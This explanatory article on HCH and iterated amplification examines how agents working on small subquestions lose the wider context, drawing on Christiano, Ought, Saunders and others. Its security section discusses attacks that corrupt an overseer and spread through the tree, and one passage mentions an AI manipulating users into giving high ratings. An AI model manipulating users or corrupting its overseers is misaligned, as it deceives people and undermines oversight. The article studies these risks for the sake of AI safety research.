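# Loss of global context in HCH and iterated amplification

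## What are HCH and iterated amplification?

Suppose a city must choose between two designs for a public transit system, and an analyst splits the decision among assistants who never see the whole of it. The analyst asks one assistant, "Which design costs less to build?", and the assistant answers correctly. But the designs differ mainly in their running costs, which the assistant can't learn from the question, and the correct answer pushes the city towards the worse design.

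HCH and iterated amplification are related ideas in AI safety research that rely on this kind of splitting. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn. Iterated amplification is a way of training AI that is meant to approximate this thought experiment. A person and many copies of the current model work on a problem together, and a new model learns to reproduce the team's answers. In both, each agent usually works on a small piece of the problem. Researchers disagree about whether the combined work still does what the first person wanted.

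### The definition of HCH

Both ideas come largely from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), first posted in January 2016, imagines a person called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best available way to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. Adam Shimi's *Epistemology of HCH* (2021) traces the idea to an earlier post by Christiano, in which a person spends a few days on a question with access to an oracle. The oracle answers any other question with the conclusion the person would have reached by the same process.

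Readers of the post pointed out that a definition that refers to itself may not define anything. Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ever stops, since if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh will do the same. Vaniver replied that it depends on Hugh's strategy. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, he creates an infinite tower of copies in which nobody does any work. If he answers what he can and splits only what he can't, the process looks as though it will end. In Vaniver's example, Hugh can't prove a mathematical conjecture but could if he had certain lemmas, so he asks for each lemma separately. A copy stuck on one lemma asks for smaller lemmas, and further down a copy finds a proof.

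A third commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that when the questions don't shrink, many different patterns of answers could satisfy the definition. In cousin_it's example, HCH returns an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition in such cases, and said that ruling out a bad solution would take deliberate work.

### A small tree

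*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking, starts with a bounded version of HCH. A human worker, H, has 15 minutes for a task and can hand parts of it to further workers, up to some total number of calls. With no limit on the calls, this is HCH. Each worker sees one workspace, which holds a question, a body that lists the subquestions the worker has asked and the answers that came back, and eventually the worker's reply.

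A worker with a question is a node in a tree, and the first node is the root. When a node asks a subquestion, it is the parent, and the node that answers is its child. A node's context is everything it can see while it works, which here is only its workspace. The decomposition is the choice of subquestions.

Ought's example is "What is 351 × 5019?", and one of the subquestions is "What is 300 × 5019?" Here is one way to complete the tree:

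| Node | Question it sees | Subquestions it asks, with the answers | Reply it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | What is 351 × 5019? | 300 × 5019? 1,505,700. 51 × 5019? 255,969. | 1,761,669 |
| Child of the root | What is 300 × 5019? | 3 × 5019? 15,057. | 1,505,700 |
| Child of the root | What is 51 × 5019? | None | 255,969 |
| Grandchild of the root | What is 3 × 5019? | None | 15,057 |

The grandchild doesn't know that its question is part of a calculation involving 351. It can't see the root, its parent's workspace, or the node working on 51 × 5019. It also doesn't know that its parent will multiply its answer by 100. If the grandchild had replied "about 15,000", which would be good enough for many people asking that question, the final product would have been off by 5,700.

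Arithmetic is an easy case, though, because everyone agrees on what a product is. The question "What is 3 × 5019?" is nearly self-contained, meaning that someone can answer it well without knowing the larger task it serves. "Which design costs less to build?" was the wrong question for the city, even though it looks just as self-contained and anyone can understand it and look up the answer.

Less obviously, context can also be lost inside a single node. In the ideal version, answers come back instantly, but real people take time, so a parent has to wait. Ought considers pausing the parent's clock, which gives the parent extra time to think, or making the parent write a simple program in advance to combine the answers, which restricts what the parent can do. Ought prefers to pause the clock and have a different worker take over the workspace whenever an answer arrives. Any thoughts the earlier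 worker didn't write down are then lost. Ought thinks this is probably acceptable as long as workers can leave notes, but a node's successive workers may not share a full understanding even of their own question.

### Weak and strong HCH

In the multiplication tree, each child receives one question, returns one answer, and has no further part. Researchers now call this weak HCH. Shimi explains that the original definition got this name after Christiano extended it in a second post, *Strong HCH*. "HCH" alone can therefore mean either form, and Christiano himself came to use it for the strong one.

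Accounts of what the strong form adds differ slightly. Ought attributes "internal dialog" to Christiano's second post. A parent creates a child and gets a pointer, or reference, to it. When the parent sends the child a message, it gets back a reply and a new pointer to the child as it is after the exchange. The parent can then message that version again, return to an earlier one, or pass the pointer to another node.

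Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) distinguishes weak from strong HCH differently. In his usage, nodes in weak HCH exchange ordinary text, while nodes in strong HCH exchange text that may contain pointers to more text of any length. A node in strong HCH can therefore work with a book while reading only a few sentences of it. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* gives a third description, in which the agents communicate directly with each other and read and write a shared external memory. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable representation of his views, though he might have put many small points differently.

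Most of this is compatible. Hubinger was asking which problems such trees can solve in principle, and he needed only pointers to text for that. Stored messages that nodes reach through pointers can also serve many of the purposes of a shared memory. The main difference is whether a node may overwrite what others have stored. Ought's basic design of pointers and dialogue doesn't allow this, so a pointer always leads to the same fixed version of a text or an agent. The restriction limits how much context a node needs. If stored records can't change, a node can follow a single instruction, "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." A node that could alter records used in distant parts of the tree would have to consider the needs of nodes it knows nothing about.

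The most useful reading is therefore the one closest to Christiano's extension. In weak HCH, a node receives a question, asks subquestions and returns an answer. In strong HCH, nodes can also hold ongoing exchanges and pass each other pointers to data and to other nodes. A child node that is confused by its question might then get it clarified, but only if some node uses these abilities to do so.

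### From the tree to a training loop

Nobody can run HCH, because nobody has an unlimited supply of copies of one person. Iterated amplification, also known as iterated distillation and amplification or IDA, replaces the copies with a model and improves the model in rounds:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H is the human and A[n] is the model after n rounds. Amplify(H, A[n]) stands for H working with several copies of A[n]. In this step, called amplification, H splits the question, the copies answer the pieces, and H combines the results. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* describes amplification more generally as enhancing the abilities of an overseer, human or AI. Distil stands for distillation, or training a faster model to reproduce this team's answers without repeating its work. H then works with copies of the new model in the next round.

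Multiplication might be learned over several rounds. The first assistant, A[0], is useless, so H ignores it and works out products like 3 × 5019 alone. A[1] learns to do the same. To find 300 × 5019, H then asks a copy of A[1] for 3 × 5019, gets 15,057, and adds two zeros. A[2] learns to answer 300 × 5019 directly. In the next round, the team can work out 351 × 5019.

If distillation lost nothing, HCH would be the limit of this process. A[1] would answer as H does alone, A[2] would answer as H does with helpers who each think like H alone, and A[n] would match a tree n levels deep. HCH is the infinitely deep tree. Real training falls short of this. Christiano distinguishes a predictor's best guess at what HCH would say from its guess at what a person would say after consulting that same predictor. The second is easier to build and will generally predict worse.

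Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) built a working version in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They recorded H's decisions in transcripts, each containing a question, its subquestions, their subanswers and the final answer. One model learned from these transcripts to imitate how H split questions and combined subanswers. This model then replaced H and worked with the assistant to produce many question-and-answer pairs, from which the assistant learned. They tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a network of 64 points. The assistant did almost as well as a model trained on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H for each problem, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples.

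In these experiments, however, H was a hand-written algorithm, and the subquestions were as clear as "What is 3 × 5019?" For instance, to apply a shuffle 32 times to an item, the algorithm asked where the item lands after 16 shuffles, and then where the item in that position lands after 16 more. Nobody could misread the purpose of such a question. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. The results also don't show what a node loses by working in isolation.

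Iterated amplification can't be compared simply with HCH, because the trained model doesn't keep the tree. Each round uses a single step of splitting, and the finished model answers directly and may well learn to treat a problem as a whole. Christiano and colleagues count this in the method's favour, since solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient. So a trained model need not work with as little context as the grandchild in the multiplication tree. But it learned from answers that a team assembled from separate pieces, and if H tends to ask the wrong questions, the model has no better answers to learn from.

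### Why researchers proposed them

Machine learning needs a training signal, a way to tell how well the system is doing. In Go the rules supply one, and for labelling photographs a person can. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train systems for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, which no single person can perform or judge well. Waiting for results is possible but slow (about ten years in their transit example). The usual alternative is to reward something easier to measure, but this can go badly. For example, a system that learns to raise users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate them into giving high ratings.

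In iterated amplification, people only have to make judgements that they are able to make. The process uses no outside measure of a good answer. What counts as good depends on which subquestions H asks and how H weighs the replies, which usually involves values as well as facts. In the transit example, H, or a model that has learned from H, has to decide how to trade immediate costs against distant ones. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because the next model can learn from ten copies that together do 10 per cent better than one.

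The hope was that many modest steps would add up to a large result. Christiano was asked what a tree could do with ten levels, ten subquestions per person and one day of thought each. He guessed that it might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days, or roughly three million years of work. Cousin_it objected that one day isn't enough for anyone to become fluent even in calculus. Christiano was also unsure that the result would stay faithful to the person. He wrote that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect their interests, and he left open whether a prudent human could have both.

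Both methods depend on people being able to split tasks well. OpenAI's announcement of iterated amplification, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), assumes that a person who is given a piece of a task can identify clear smaller components of it, and can also do very small instances, such as judging whether one line in a log file is suspicious. Its example is defending a computer network, which a person might split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The node given the interactions probably could not say much about them unless its parent passed on what the other nodes had found, and a log line may look suspicious only beside other lines.

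Ought's *Factored Cognition* turned this assumption into a research programme. It asks whether people can solve difficult problems by combining small, "mostly context-free contributions" from agents who don't know the big picture. What each agent sees is limited partly because the agent has little time and, in some versions of the scheme, partly for safety.

Researchers have since pursued the same aim with methods other than the original loop. In 2025 Google DeepMind set out a safety approach that includes "amplified oversight", in which researchers reduce a question too hard to supervise directly to questions they expect people can supervise. Its leading example is a form of debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. Debate handles context differently. Christiano and colleagues observe that iterated amplification sends each subquestion to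 an independent copy of the model, whereas in a debate the subquestions go to debaters who are already defending an answer to the top-level question.

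## Why does each agent see so little?

The definition of HCH doesn't require a node to work with a small context. Hugh could have a month and a library for every question. The 15-minute limit and the single workspace in Ought's version are design choices. Researchers have defended limits like these for different reasons, which don't all support the same limits. For instance, a shortage of training data is a reason to keep tasks short, while a fear of harmful text is a reason to keep inputs short, even if the node spends a long time thinking about them.

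### Cheap data and a full record

Iterated amplification learns from people's decisions, and those people have to be paid. Christiano and colleagues needed 24,000 calls for one toy problem, and a program answered them. If a person had spent 10 minutes on each call, the work would have taken 4,000 hours, or about two years full-time. At a whole working day per call, it would have taken one person nearly a century.

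Small contexts also recur often. Ought's plan for automation began with storing each worker's action with the context that prompted it, and reusing the action whenever the same context reappeared. Applying one instruction to every item in a list, for example, produces the same few subquestions each time, whereas a question that comes with a page of background will hardly ever recur word for word. Making tasks ever smaller isn't always more efficient, though, because every worker needs time to read the context and write up the result, and a worker with two minutes might do nothing else.

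Ought's other reason for short tasks is that they leave a record of the reasoning. This reason would hold even if a model could imitate a person's answer after 1,000 days of thought as easily as after ten minutes, so that splitting questions saved no data. Someone who works on a problem for months builds up hunches and plans that no observer can read. If each workspace goes to a different person for a short time, whatever passes from one person to the next has to be in writing. A bad result can then come about only through recorded steps, each of which somebody was willing to take. Ought described this as far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point than supervising only a system's inputs and outputs.

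A reader of Ought's work objected that distillation discards the record. If the next model sees only root questions and root answers, the answers might as well come from a few experts discussing the problem normally, which would be much quicker. The best reply is probably that the experts' answers can reflect motives and mistakes they never wrote down, and the model will learn those too. Written records only help with this if someone reads them. The argument is about what a node remembers privately, so it doesn't rule out a long written context. A worker could read 200 pages of background and still carry nothing hidden into the next task.

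### Attacks on an overseer

The argument for giving each agent tiny inputs is about security. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano considers two ways a copy of himself might stop cooperating with the rest of the tree. The first is by chance. He imagines having a destructive urge on one day in a million. A large group can cope with this because it is very unlikely to contain more than one such copy at a time. The second is by encountering something that would corrupt any copy, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Showing that argument to ten copies instead of one would corrupt all ten. Christiano calls a series of messages that has this effect an attack.

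In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), William Saunders gives blackmail and misleading philosophy as examples of attacks on an overseer, meaning the person working at a node. An adversary could plant an attack in the original question, or an overseer could come across one by chance, which becomes more likely as the tree grows. The corrupted overseer can then try to pass the attack on to other nodes through messages.

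Christiano hopes to prevent this by splitting every question into pieces that are simpler than the simplest attack. To say what "simpler" means, he imagines a well-meaning person picking questions at random by a mixture of methods. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking the question Q, then the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Common questions are therefore simple and rare ones complex. Half the time, the imagined person picks a question and then one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. "When did this happen?" might come up under "Was this a cause of the Great Depression?" or under "Was this a consequence of the Spanish flu?", so it collects probability from many possible parents. If each parent has N subquestions, then for a subquestion Q′ with possible parents Q₁, Q₂ and so on,

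µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

So Q′ is simpler than its actual parent as long as that parent accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the total in the brackets. With N = 16 subquestions per parent, the limit is 1/32. Roughly, someone who reads only the subquestion should have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which question it came from.

On this argument, the child is safe partly because it doesn't know the larger task. Christiano doesn't treat this ignorance as strictly necessary, because a subquestion can be simpler than its parent for other reasons, and he is sure that his definition of complexity isn't the right one. But the argument directly conflicts with the idea that a child should know what its answer is for.

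### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

Simple questions still have to be safe, and Christiano proposes testing this by having people search for attacks among them. One person inventing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would produce two million. He suspects that people actively looking for attacks would find them between ten and a thousand times as often as random sampling would, which would make a test equivalent to 100 million random questions feasible. He would feel "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ questions contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰, but he doesn't know where in between the attacks would begin. These are intuitions about a search he had not run.

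Saunders reads the figures as sizes for the whole set of inputs that an overseer may ever see. He calls an overseer restricted in this way low-bandwidth. The restriction covers the answers to subquestions as well as the original question, although the overseer can pass on larger material unread, by pointer. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day and reads as much as the time allows. Saunders had pictured this kind of overseer from many of Christiano's posts before he read the one on security.

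Picking one item out of 10⁸ takes about 27 bits of information, and picking one out of 10³⁰ takes about 100. Saunders converts the two figures into more familiar units:

| What the overseer may read | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
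| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The first row is a generous estimate, since it assumes English is predictable enough to need only about 2.6 bits per word. Even so, the upper figure, which Christiano considers unsafe, amounts to about two ordinary sentences.

Saunders thinks that people confuse the two kinds of overseer when they judge the method. The high-bandwidth version seems plausible because it learns from people reasoning more or less as they normally do, with their common sense intact, and some version of it could run with existing technology. But it has no defence against attacks that spread. Christiano's optimism, as Saunders understands it, was mainly about the low-bandwidth version. Someone who finds the high-bandwidth version intuitive and also counts Christiano's confidence in the low-bandwidth one will end up overconfident. Saunders became more nervous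 about the approach once he had separated the two.

### The lookup table

If the set of possible inputs is finite, a lookup table can replace the human. Saunders points out that one could ask the person for a response to every input and store the responses in a table. Each node would then look up its input and follow the entry, which might be to ask a subquestion or return an answer. At 30 seconds per entry, about 400 people could fill in a table for 10⁸ inputs in a year. Nobody could write one for 10³⁰ inputs, but the same argument applies. Anyone who doubts that a tree of lookup tables could do some task should also doubt that a tree of low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

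Christiano accepts the comparison and sees some appeal in it, because if a tree of such tables could become arbitrarily capable, the table would be a small "core" for reasoning that researchers could study directly. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that amplification, if it works well, would use a core that people explicitly understand rather than a messier one learned from humans.

Wei Dai, whose comments on Christiano's posts shaped much of this debate, asked why people are needed at all if the overseers only carry out mechanical steps, since a programmer could write those steps as an ordinary algorithm. Christiano answered that a person restricted to small inputs is still far more expressive than hand-written code. More importantly, he said, the algorithm might work but be too slow to use, and repeated distillation could make it fast enough. In either case, the individual node understands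 its task no better, so any judgement the tree has must come from the way the table's entries combine.

### What people know only when they see the whole

In Dai's example, a bilingual person can translate a sentence by reading it but mostly can't explain how. The person can use this knowledge only with the whole sentence in view, so it can't be split among several people along with the sentence. Christiano concedes the point and proposes "to go on breaking tasks down anyway." Translation quality will fall, and after enough rounds the overseer may know no French and be able to suggest little more than consulting a dictionary. He calls this an impoverished overseer, one who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He hopes the system can learn the missing knowledge from outside sources, including human experts.

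Dai suspected that the damage would extend beyond skills like translation, because people may hold their knowledge of what a request means, and of how to be helpful, in the same inaccessible form. Much of language is ambiguous, and a reader with a shallow grasp of it often doesn't notice. An overseer trained in small pieces would then take requests too literally without knowing that it had misread them. Dai also doubted that outside experts would solve this. An attack can corrupt an expert whom the system consults in large chunks, and consulting in small chunks loses the same knowledge as before.

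Christiano replied that such misunderstandings are failures of competence, which he considers less dangerous than a system that works against its user. He hopes to find an overseer that is poor at modelling the user and spotting ambiguity at first but improves with amplification. He also offered some evidence that examining small pieces can replace seeing the whole, from three rounds he had played of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows. One debater claims that the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears, supports that with a claim about lines meeting at 60 degrees, and continues down to a single pixel, which the judge is allowed to look at. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same chain upwards from pixels to "cat".

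The game suggests that small pieces can be enough to check an answer, but three rounds are weak evidence, and the game is easier than the task it stands for. The debaters could see the whole image when they chose their claims, and only the judge worked from a single pixel. A tree of low-bandwidth overseers would also have to find the answer, without any overseer seeing the whole image.

Evan Hubinger was more doubtful. In a later discussion with Dai, he wrote that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive, meaning about as capable as AI that developers train without such restrictions. He said it would be nice if it worked, but he expected some way of filtering out strange inputs to work better. He made the remark in passing, without a detailed argument. Dai recalled that Christiano had most recently been evenly split between the two kinds of overseer.

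Hubinger's preference fits with his earlier argument in *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (posted as evhub, 2019). He argued that a claim about a model's behavior can be verified only by testing every input, while a claim about its internal workings can be verified by inspecting the model. A low-bandwidth overseer makes it possible to test every input. If researchers could establish a model's safety from its internals, they would have less need to keep its inputs small. Saunders also reports that Christiano saw some chance of making the high-bandwidth version secure by training the final model to behave well in the worst case, even if the overseer remained open to attack.

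Without a solution of that kind, adding context means giving something up. Suppose the analyst in the transit example asks the child, "Which design costs less to build?" and adds a note saying, "The council wants the lowest total cost over thirty years, and expects running costs to differ more than building costs." The child can now see that a construction figure alone will mislead its parent. But the question has grown from 6 words to 26, which at 2.6 bits per word is about 68 bits, or some 10²⁰ possible inputs. That is far too many to test and well inside the range where Christiano was unsure. The child can also now guess quite well what the parent is working on. The parent could instead let the child spend a day reading the council's files, but then each training record takes a day to make. And if the child keeps what it learned for its next question, the written record no longer contains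 everything its answers depend on.

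## What can an agent not tell from its question alone?

The analyst in the transit example asked which design costs less to build, and the child answered correctly. Now suppose a second city sends the same question, word for word. A national grant pays for this city's construction and a private operator will cover the running costs, so the design that costs less to build is the better choice there. A child that sees only the question can't tell the two cities apart, however clever or careful it is. The best it can do is guess what people who ask this usually want.

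Missing context can spoil a question in different ways. An ambiguous question has more than one reading. A wrong question has one clear reading, but its correct answer doesn't serve the parent's purpose. An overtaken question was good when the parent asked it, but something another branch found out made it pointless.

### Ambiguous, wrong and overtaken questions

Suppose the analyst also asks, "How long is the proposed line?" The answer could be a distance or a journey time, and a distance could be in kilometres or miles. Ought describes a similar case, in which a child would like to ask its parent which unit would be most useful. A child is more likely to notice ambiguity than the other two problems, because both readings are there in the question, but it still can't tell which one the parent meant. It may also miss the ambiguity, which was Wei Dai's worry about overseers with a shallow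 grasp of language. If it replies "14", meaning kilometres, a parent who wanted minutes may use the figure without checking.

"Which design costs less to build?" has only one sensible reading, so even a careful reader would see no need to ask for clarification. Programmers call the everyday version of this mistake the XY problem. Someone wants to do Y, decides that X is the way to do it, and asks for help only with X. For example, a person asks how to extract the last three characters of a file name when they really want the file's extension, which may be longer than three characters. An experienced helper asks what the characters are for. Some statisticians have proposed calling the right answer to the wrong question an "error of the third kind", the first two kinds being false positives and false negatives.

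Almost any question is wrong for some purpose, so a child that was suspicious of every question would nearly always find a reason to object. If the child in the file-name case added every caveat that might matter to somebody, its parent would have to read them all and would again be doing much of the work itself.

A question can also be overtaken by the answer to another. Suppose one of the two transit designs needs a tunnel under a river. The analyst asks one child which design costs less to build and another whether the ground can support a tunnel. The ground turns out to be too soft, so only one design is left and the cost comparison is no longer useful. It was still reasonable to ask both questions in parallel, because asking one at a time is slower and a parent often can't know in advance which answer will make the others irrelevant.

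In this simple case the analyst sees both replies and can discard the comparison, so the only damage is some wasted effort. The problem is worse if the ground can support a tunnel, but only with a reinforced lining that doubles the price. The child studying the ground replies, "Yes, with a reinforced lining." It leaves out the price because nobody asked about money, and it doesn't know that another child is comparing costs. That child's comparison was correct for the original plans, but it now lists the tunnel at half its real price. The analyst receives both replies with no indication that the lining changes the price.

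### When the solution lies in another branch

Real engineering projects mix these problems together. An engineer who has worked on many design teams gives this as a reason to doubt that factored cognition can be both safe enough and capable enough. The engineer grants that ten people can design a better and more complex product than any one of them could alone, but they have to keep explaining things to each other until each understands much of what the others are doing. The engineer thinks a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time would ruin the project, because nobody would understand their own part well enough to do it.

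The engineer's last job involved sketching algorithms, working out how much signal would survive between transmitter and receiver, reading the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, and finding out what the users needed. Others on the team were better at some of these tasks, but one person had to understand them all, because a problem with a laser is sometimes best solved by changing the algorithm, and a problem with a chip by realising that the users need something slightly different.

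Suppose a tree is given such a project, and the instrument's signal is too weak against the background noise. The root splits the work by component, and one node receives the question, "Which laser in our price range would double the signal?" It searches the catalogues and finds one. But if the noise is random, averaging four readings in software would halve it. That would improve the measurement as much as doubling the signal, and the team could keep its current laser. The node responsible for the software, however, has a question about processing speed and doesn't know that the signal is weak.

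So the laser question was wrong from the start. If the software node had already decided to average readings for its own reasons, the question would also have become unnecessary. It's slightly ambiguous too, since "double the signal" could refer to the power of the light or to the voltage at the detector. The node answering it can't discover any of these problems by studying lasers.

Copies of one person would have an advantage over this engineer's colleagues because they all start with the same knowledge, so if one copy knows about averaging, they all do. But a copy can know a fact and still not think of it at the right moment. The engineer pictures understanding as many small pieces of knowledge that mostly go unused until something prompts them. For example, "Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac" isn't quite true, but a programmer can safely rely on it because the exceptions come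 to mind when they matter. Seeing a file path is enough to remind the programmer how paths work on the two systems.

In a team meeting, someone can sit quietly for an hour, then hear a colleague's idea and say they tried it last week without success. The engineer compares factored cognition to a meeting in which each person presents a report and leaves. A child that answers "Yes, the code will run the same on both" has finished its work before another node writes the file path that makes the answer false. Someone writing about factored cognition at the time accepted that the problem was real but said it might still have a solution. The engineer agreed but remained sceptical.

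### Why the parent may not notice either

The parent receives a correct answer to the question it asked, so repeating the calculation or asking somebody else will only confirm it. The fault is in the question, and to find it the parent may need the knowledge it was hoping to do without. In the first city, the analyst would have to know that the designs differ mostly in their running costs. Whoever looked up the building costs may well have had the running costs on the next page, but didn't know what the question was for and so had no reason to mention them.

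A critic of HCH compared its agents to a business owner and a lawyer drawing up a contract. The owner knows roughly what the contract should achieve but not what the law makes possible, and the lawyer knows the law but not the business. The critic expected that an owner with legal expertise would usually get a much better contract, which is plausible but only an impression from working life. The owner and lawyer can also talk for as long as they like, while a parent and child in weak HCH get one question and one reply.

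The same critic also argued that someone who doesn't know a field well enough to tell real experts from impressive fakes probably can't tell who would be a good judge of experts either. Delegating the choice of judge leaves the same problem, because the person still has to decide whom to trust to make it.

Some failures begin with an identifiable mistake. Ought notes that a mistake by the person at the root will make the overall answer wrong, and that a wrong answer lower down can do the same if the people who use it aren't careful. A node can make itself less critical by doing very little and delegating the rest, but it then has to divide the work well and tell its parent how far to rely on the result.

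Ought also warns that a large tree might break down for "non-local reasons". Each person does their best with the context they see, and nothing they do looks like a mistake from where they are. Since nobody can see the whole tree, some failures might go unnoticed. Ought presents this as a worry and doesn't work through an example, but the reinforced tunnel would be one, because the analyst asked two sensible questions and both children answered truthfully.

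This weakens Ought's case for short tasks, which was that they leave a written record of the reasoning. A reviewer who read the tunnel workspaces one at a time would approve every step. The fault appears only when someone reads the cost comparison alongside the report on ground conditions, and a tree of 1,000 workspaces has 499,500 possible pairs. Ought suggests letting agents inspect a record of the whole tree, though it suspects that reasoning about a large tree in small pieces may be as hard as the original problem.

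### How much missing context costs

A small model can show how the cost depends on the question. It's an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has measured these quantities in a real tree. Let c be the context, a the answer the child chooses, and u(a, c) the value of that answer to the parent. A child that can see the context picks the best answer for each one. A child that can't see it has to pick a single answer and send it whatever the context happens to be. The difference between their average results is

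Loss = E[max u(a, c)] − max E[u(a, c)]

where "max" means choosing the best answer and E is the average over contexts. In the first term the child chooses after learning the context, and in the second it has to choose beforehand.

Take the question "How long is the proposed line?" and suppose the analyst is equally likely to need distances or journey times. The child has time to write one of three replies:

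| Reply | Value if the parent needs distances | Value if the parent needs journey times | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed distances | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Detailed journey times | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Rough figures for both | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A child that knows what the analyst needs scores 10 every time. Without that knowledge, its best choice is to send rough figures for both, which scores 6. The parent is then 4 points worse off, even though the child has made no mistake.

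The loss is zero when the same answer is best in every context, which is a fairly precise definition of a self-contained question.

The loss also depends on how likely each reading is. If nine parents in ten need distances, the child should send detailed distances, which scores 9 on average and cuts the loss to 1. But the failures become harder to spot. The tenth parent gets a full, confident reply that is no use, whereas at even odds every parent gets a rough reply that is some use and whose vagueness hints that the question was unclear. With these scores, guessing is better than hedging once one reading is more than 60 per cent likely, so a child that serves its parents well on average will often give no sign of doubt.

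Decision theorists call this loss the expected value of perfect information, which is the average gain from learning the context before choosing. Imperfect information is worth less, and sometimes nothing. Suppose the parent adds a hint that points to the right reading 80 per cent of the time. Following it raises the child's average from 6 to 8, half of the possible gain. A hint that is right only 60 per cent of the time adds nothing, because the child does just as well by ignoring it and sending rough figures.

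If context is harmless to read, the loss can never be negative, since a child can always ignore what it learns. Christiano doubts this assumption because he worries about attacks.

The formula also counts only the replies that the child is allowed to send. Suppose the analyst wants just the name of the design that is cheaper to build, and the child has to comply. Only one reply is then correct, so the child sends it whether or not it knows about the running costs. The formula gives a loss of zero, although the answer still misleads the city. To help with a wrong question, a child needs both the context and the freedom to answer something other than what it was asked. It could then reply, "The tunnel is cheaper to build, but over thirty years it costs more."

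Calculations like these belong to team theory, which the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed from the 1950s onwards. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group of decision-makers who have the same interests and beliefs but control different decisions, possibly using different information. The theory covers how to divide the decisions and information among the members, and what rules they should then follow. Radner places it between the theory of one person deciding under uncertainty and game theory, where the players may want different things. A tree of well-meaning copies of one person is close to a team in this sense. In the example, 4 points are lost even though parent and child want exactly the same thing.

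### Why more solvers don't correct a wrong question

The more calls a tree makes to people, the more likely it is that at least one call will go wrong. Ought concludes that a scheme has to amplify reliability along with capability. An obvious way is to give several children the same question and take the majority answer, which works well against errors in answering.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the parent asks the wrong question, and that each solver gets the answer wrong 10 per cent of the time. With one solver, everything goes right only if the question is right and the answer is too. The chance of failure is

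1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5 per cent

With five solvers, the majority is wrong only if at least three of them err, which happens 0.86 per cent of the time. The chance of failure is now

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 5.8 per cent

| Number of solvers | Chance that the majority errs | Chance of failure overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.03% |

However many solvers the parent adds, the failure rate never drops below 5 per cent. With five solvers already at work, the parent would gain much more by improving its question than by adding solvers. Halving the chance of a wrong question would cut the failure rate to 3.3 per cent.

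Agreement among the solvers can also mislead the parent into thinking it asked the right question. If the solvers answer wrong questions as accurately as right ones, five matching answers don't change the probability that the question was wrong.

These figures assume that the solvers' errors are independent of one another and of whether the question is right, that a wrong question always leads to failure, and that no solver points out that the question is wrong. In HCH, copies of one person will tend to make the same mistakes, so extra copies help even less than the table suggests. The figures could also be too pessimistic. Three solvers who err might each give a different answer, and a parent that compared the replies could still pick out the right one. A wrong question may also do no harm if the parent gives its answer little weight.

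The 5 per cent applies to a single question, and a deep tree contains many. If a result depends on a path of ten questions all being right, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the path fails about 40 per cent of the time, even if every solver is perfect. In a real tree some nodes would probably notice an error and ask again, so 40 per cent is pessimistic, but adding solvers would not lower it.

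### Is the first split a single point of failure?

Every later question in a tree depends on the root's first choices, so a mistake there can make all the work below it useless. The critic who raised the example of the owner and the lawyer considers this a limit on what HCH can do, however much labour is available. If the person at the top doesn't convey what they want to the agents directly below, the tree can't correct the error, because only that person knows what the question was for.

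A defender of HCH replied that the person at the top wouldn't split a complex question immediately, but could forward it unaltered to something like a scientific community. Many teams would try different approaches, others would criticise and condense their work, and others would judge which approaches looked promising. The pointers in strong HCH would let the teams refer to each other's work and to the original question. HCH isn't meant to be efficient, so it could devote more than 99 per cent of its effort to checks like these. The defender also imagined each node as a carefully chosen group of people with good tools and plenty of data, rather than a single person.

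The redundancy model gives this reply some support. Suppose five teams each receive the whole question and split it differently. Each has its own 5 per cent chance of asking the wrong thing and 10 per cent chance of answering badly, so each fails 14.5 per cent of the time, as before. Because the wrong questions are now independent too, a majority of the teams fails only 2.4 per cent of the time, well below the old limit. The gain shrinks if the teams share blind spots. If half of the 5 per cent risk comes from mistakes that all five teams would make together, the failure rate is 4.0 per cent. Teams made of the same people would probably share many blind spots.

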